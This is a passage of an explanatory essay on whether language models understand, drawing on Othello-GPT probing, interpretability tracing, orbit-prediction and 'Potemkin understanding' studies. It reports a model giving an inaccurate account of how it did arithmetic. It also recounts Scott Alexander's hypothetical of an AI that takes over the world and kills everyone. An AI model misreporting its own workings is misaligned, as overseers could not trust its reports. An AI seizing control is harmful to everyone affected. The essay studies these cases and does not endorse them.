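The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context, and the other term is the uncertainty that the context would remove. Suppose a builder shouts "Slab!", which is equally likely to mean "bring me a slab", "mind that slab", "stop cutting the slab" or "the slab is cracked". Everyone on the site can see which he means. Someone who has only the word faces 2 bits of uncertainty, all of it due to missing context, and can't guess right more than a quarter of the time. Cheng and Cotterell prove limits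 of this kind for any system that works from the utterance alone, including a perfect learner with unlimited text.

The proof is sound, but it supports the octopus argument less than it first seems to. The limit comes from missing information, so it applies equally to a person who hears "Slab!" in a recording. A language model also usually sees the rest of the document, which supplies some of the context. And the limit concerns what a speaker meant on one occasion. A model could be unable to tell which of the four things the builder wanted and still know exactly what each would involve.

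### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers can also examine a network directly to see what its answers depend on. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. The state must carry information about the square, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions. The state must also be part of the mechanism that causes the behaviour. Researchers check this by altering the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

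The best-known experiment of this kind is Othello-GPT, by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022). In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, and tested it on games that started with that move. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the model can't have been recalling games it had seen.

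The researchers next trained separate small networks, called probes, to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when they read an untrained model. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probes would read a different disc on one square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it. These results come close to meeting all of Yetman's conditions. They show that predicting a sequence can lead a network to represent what produced the sequence, though only for a simple game in which a single board explains everything.

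A model doesn't always begin with such a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first it memorised the sums in its training data. With further training it developed a general procedure that also worked for sums it hadn't seen, and then discarded the memorised answers. During the first stage, its perfect score on the training sums wasn't evidence that it could add.

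Large language models are harder to study, but in 2025 Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated an internal representation of Texas before producing "Austin". When the researchers replaced this representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

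To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Its explanation was unreliable, but its method was more general than recalling a stored answer. The part that handled final digits was also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic, for example when the model worked out the year of a journal from its volume number. The researchers said their technique gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the rest of the model may not be equally orderly.

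### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that has learned Newtonian mechanics, but it did badly. When they searched for a formula that described its answers, they found a meaningless one with a sine inside another sine, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

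This isn't very surprising, since Kepler could predict orbits from their shapes decades before Newton explained them. But Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, unlike a set of rules for orbits. The experiment is good evidence against Sutskever's inference that a network that predicts data well must have learned the process that produced it. It is weaker evidence about GPT-N, whose training text states Newton's law thousands of times.

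Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in Othello. When they trained models further to reconstruct the whole board, the models often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the right one. The models had learned what they needed to predict moves but represented the rest of the board less accurately. This doesn't contradict Li's results, but it suggests that a model may represent a situation in detail only where its training rewarded detail.

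People usually can't explain an idea well unless they can also use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models did so correctly 94% of the time. They then asked the models to recognise, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. On a scale where 0 is faultless and 1 is no better than guessing, the models' failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for writing and editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

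These were models of 2024 and early 2025, and the failure rates have probably fallen since, but the lesson about tests is more lasting. Asking students to define a concept tests their understanding because those who define it correctly can usually apply it. If models fail in ways that students don't, the same question measures much less, and a high score on an exam designed for people is weaker evidence of general ability.

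### GPT-X and the alien archaeologists

Scott Alexander doubted in 2022 that how a system produces its behaviour would matter much if the system were powerful enough. In a thought experiment on his blog under the heading *GPT-X*, a future language model takes over the world and kills everyone. Thousands of years later, alien archaeologists notice that its training data included Alexander the Great and Caesar, and conclude that it was only matching patterns from their campaigns and never showed any true intelligence.

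The aliens could even be right. Someone who shares Pinker's view of intelligence might call GPT-X an extremely dangerous gadget, and Block might find its processing too simple to count as intelligent, but its victims would have been harmed just the same. Likewise, a correct proof or a cure would be worth just as much if it came from a system that understood nothing. OpenAI's charter takes this functional view when it defines AGI by the work a system can do, and so do Legg and Hutter when they score an agent only by its rewards.

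This is a persuasive reason not to make a machine's importance depend on whether it understands. But the mechanism still matters, because Alexander's story assumes that GPT-X succeeds, and the aliens already know how the war ended. Someone trying to predict the outcome would want to know whether GPT-X could handle a situation that no general in its training data had faced, and might not be able to tell from its record in familiar situations.

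Two systems can score the same on a test and still differ in how well they would handle problems outside it. Suppose one adding machine stores the answers to all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and another has learned to add digit by digit, carrying where necessary. Both get a perfect score on every three-digit test. Whether either understands addition is a philosophical question, and the answer wouldn't change their scores. But inspecting how they work would show that the second is the one to trust with four-digit numbers, because its method still applies and the first machine has no stored answers for them.
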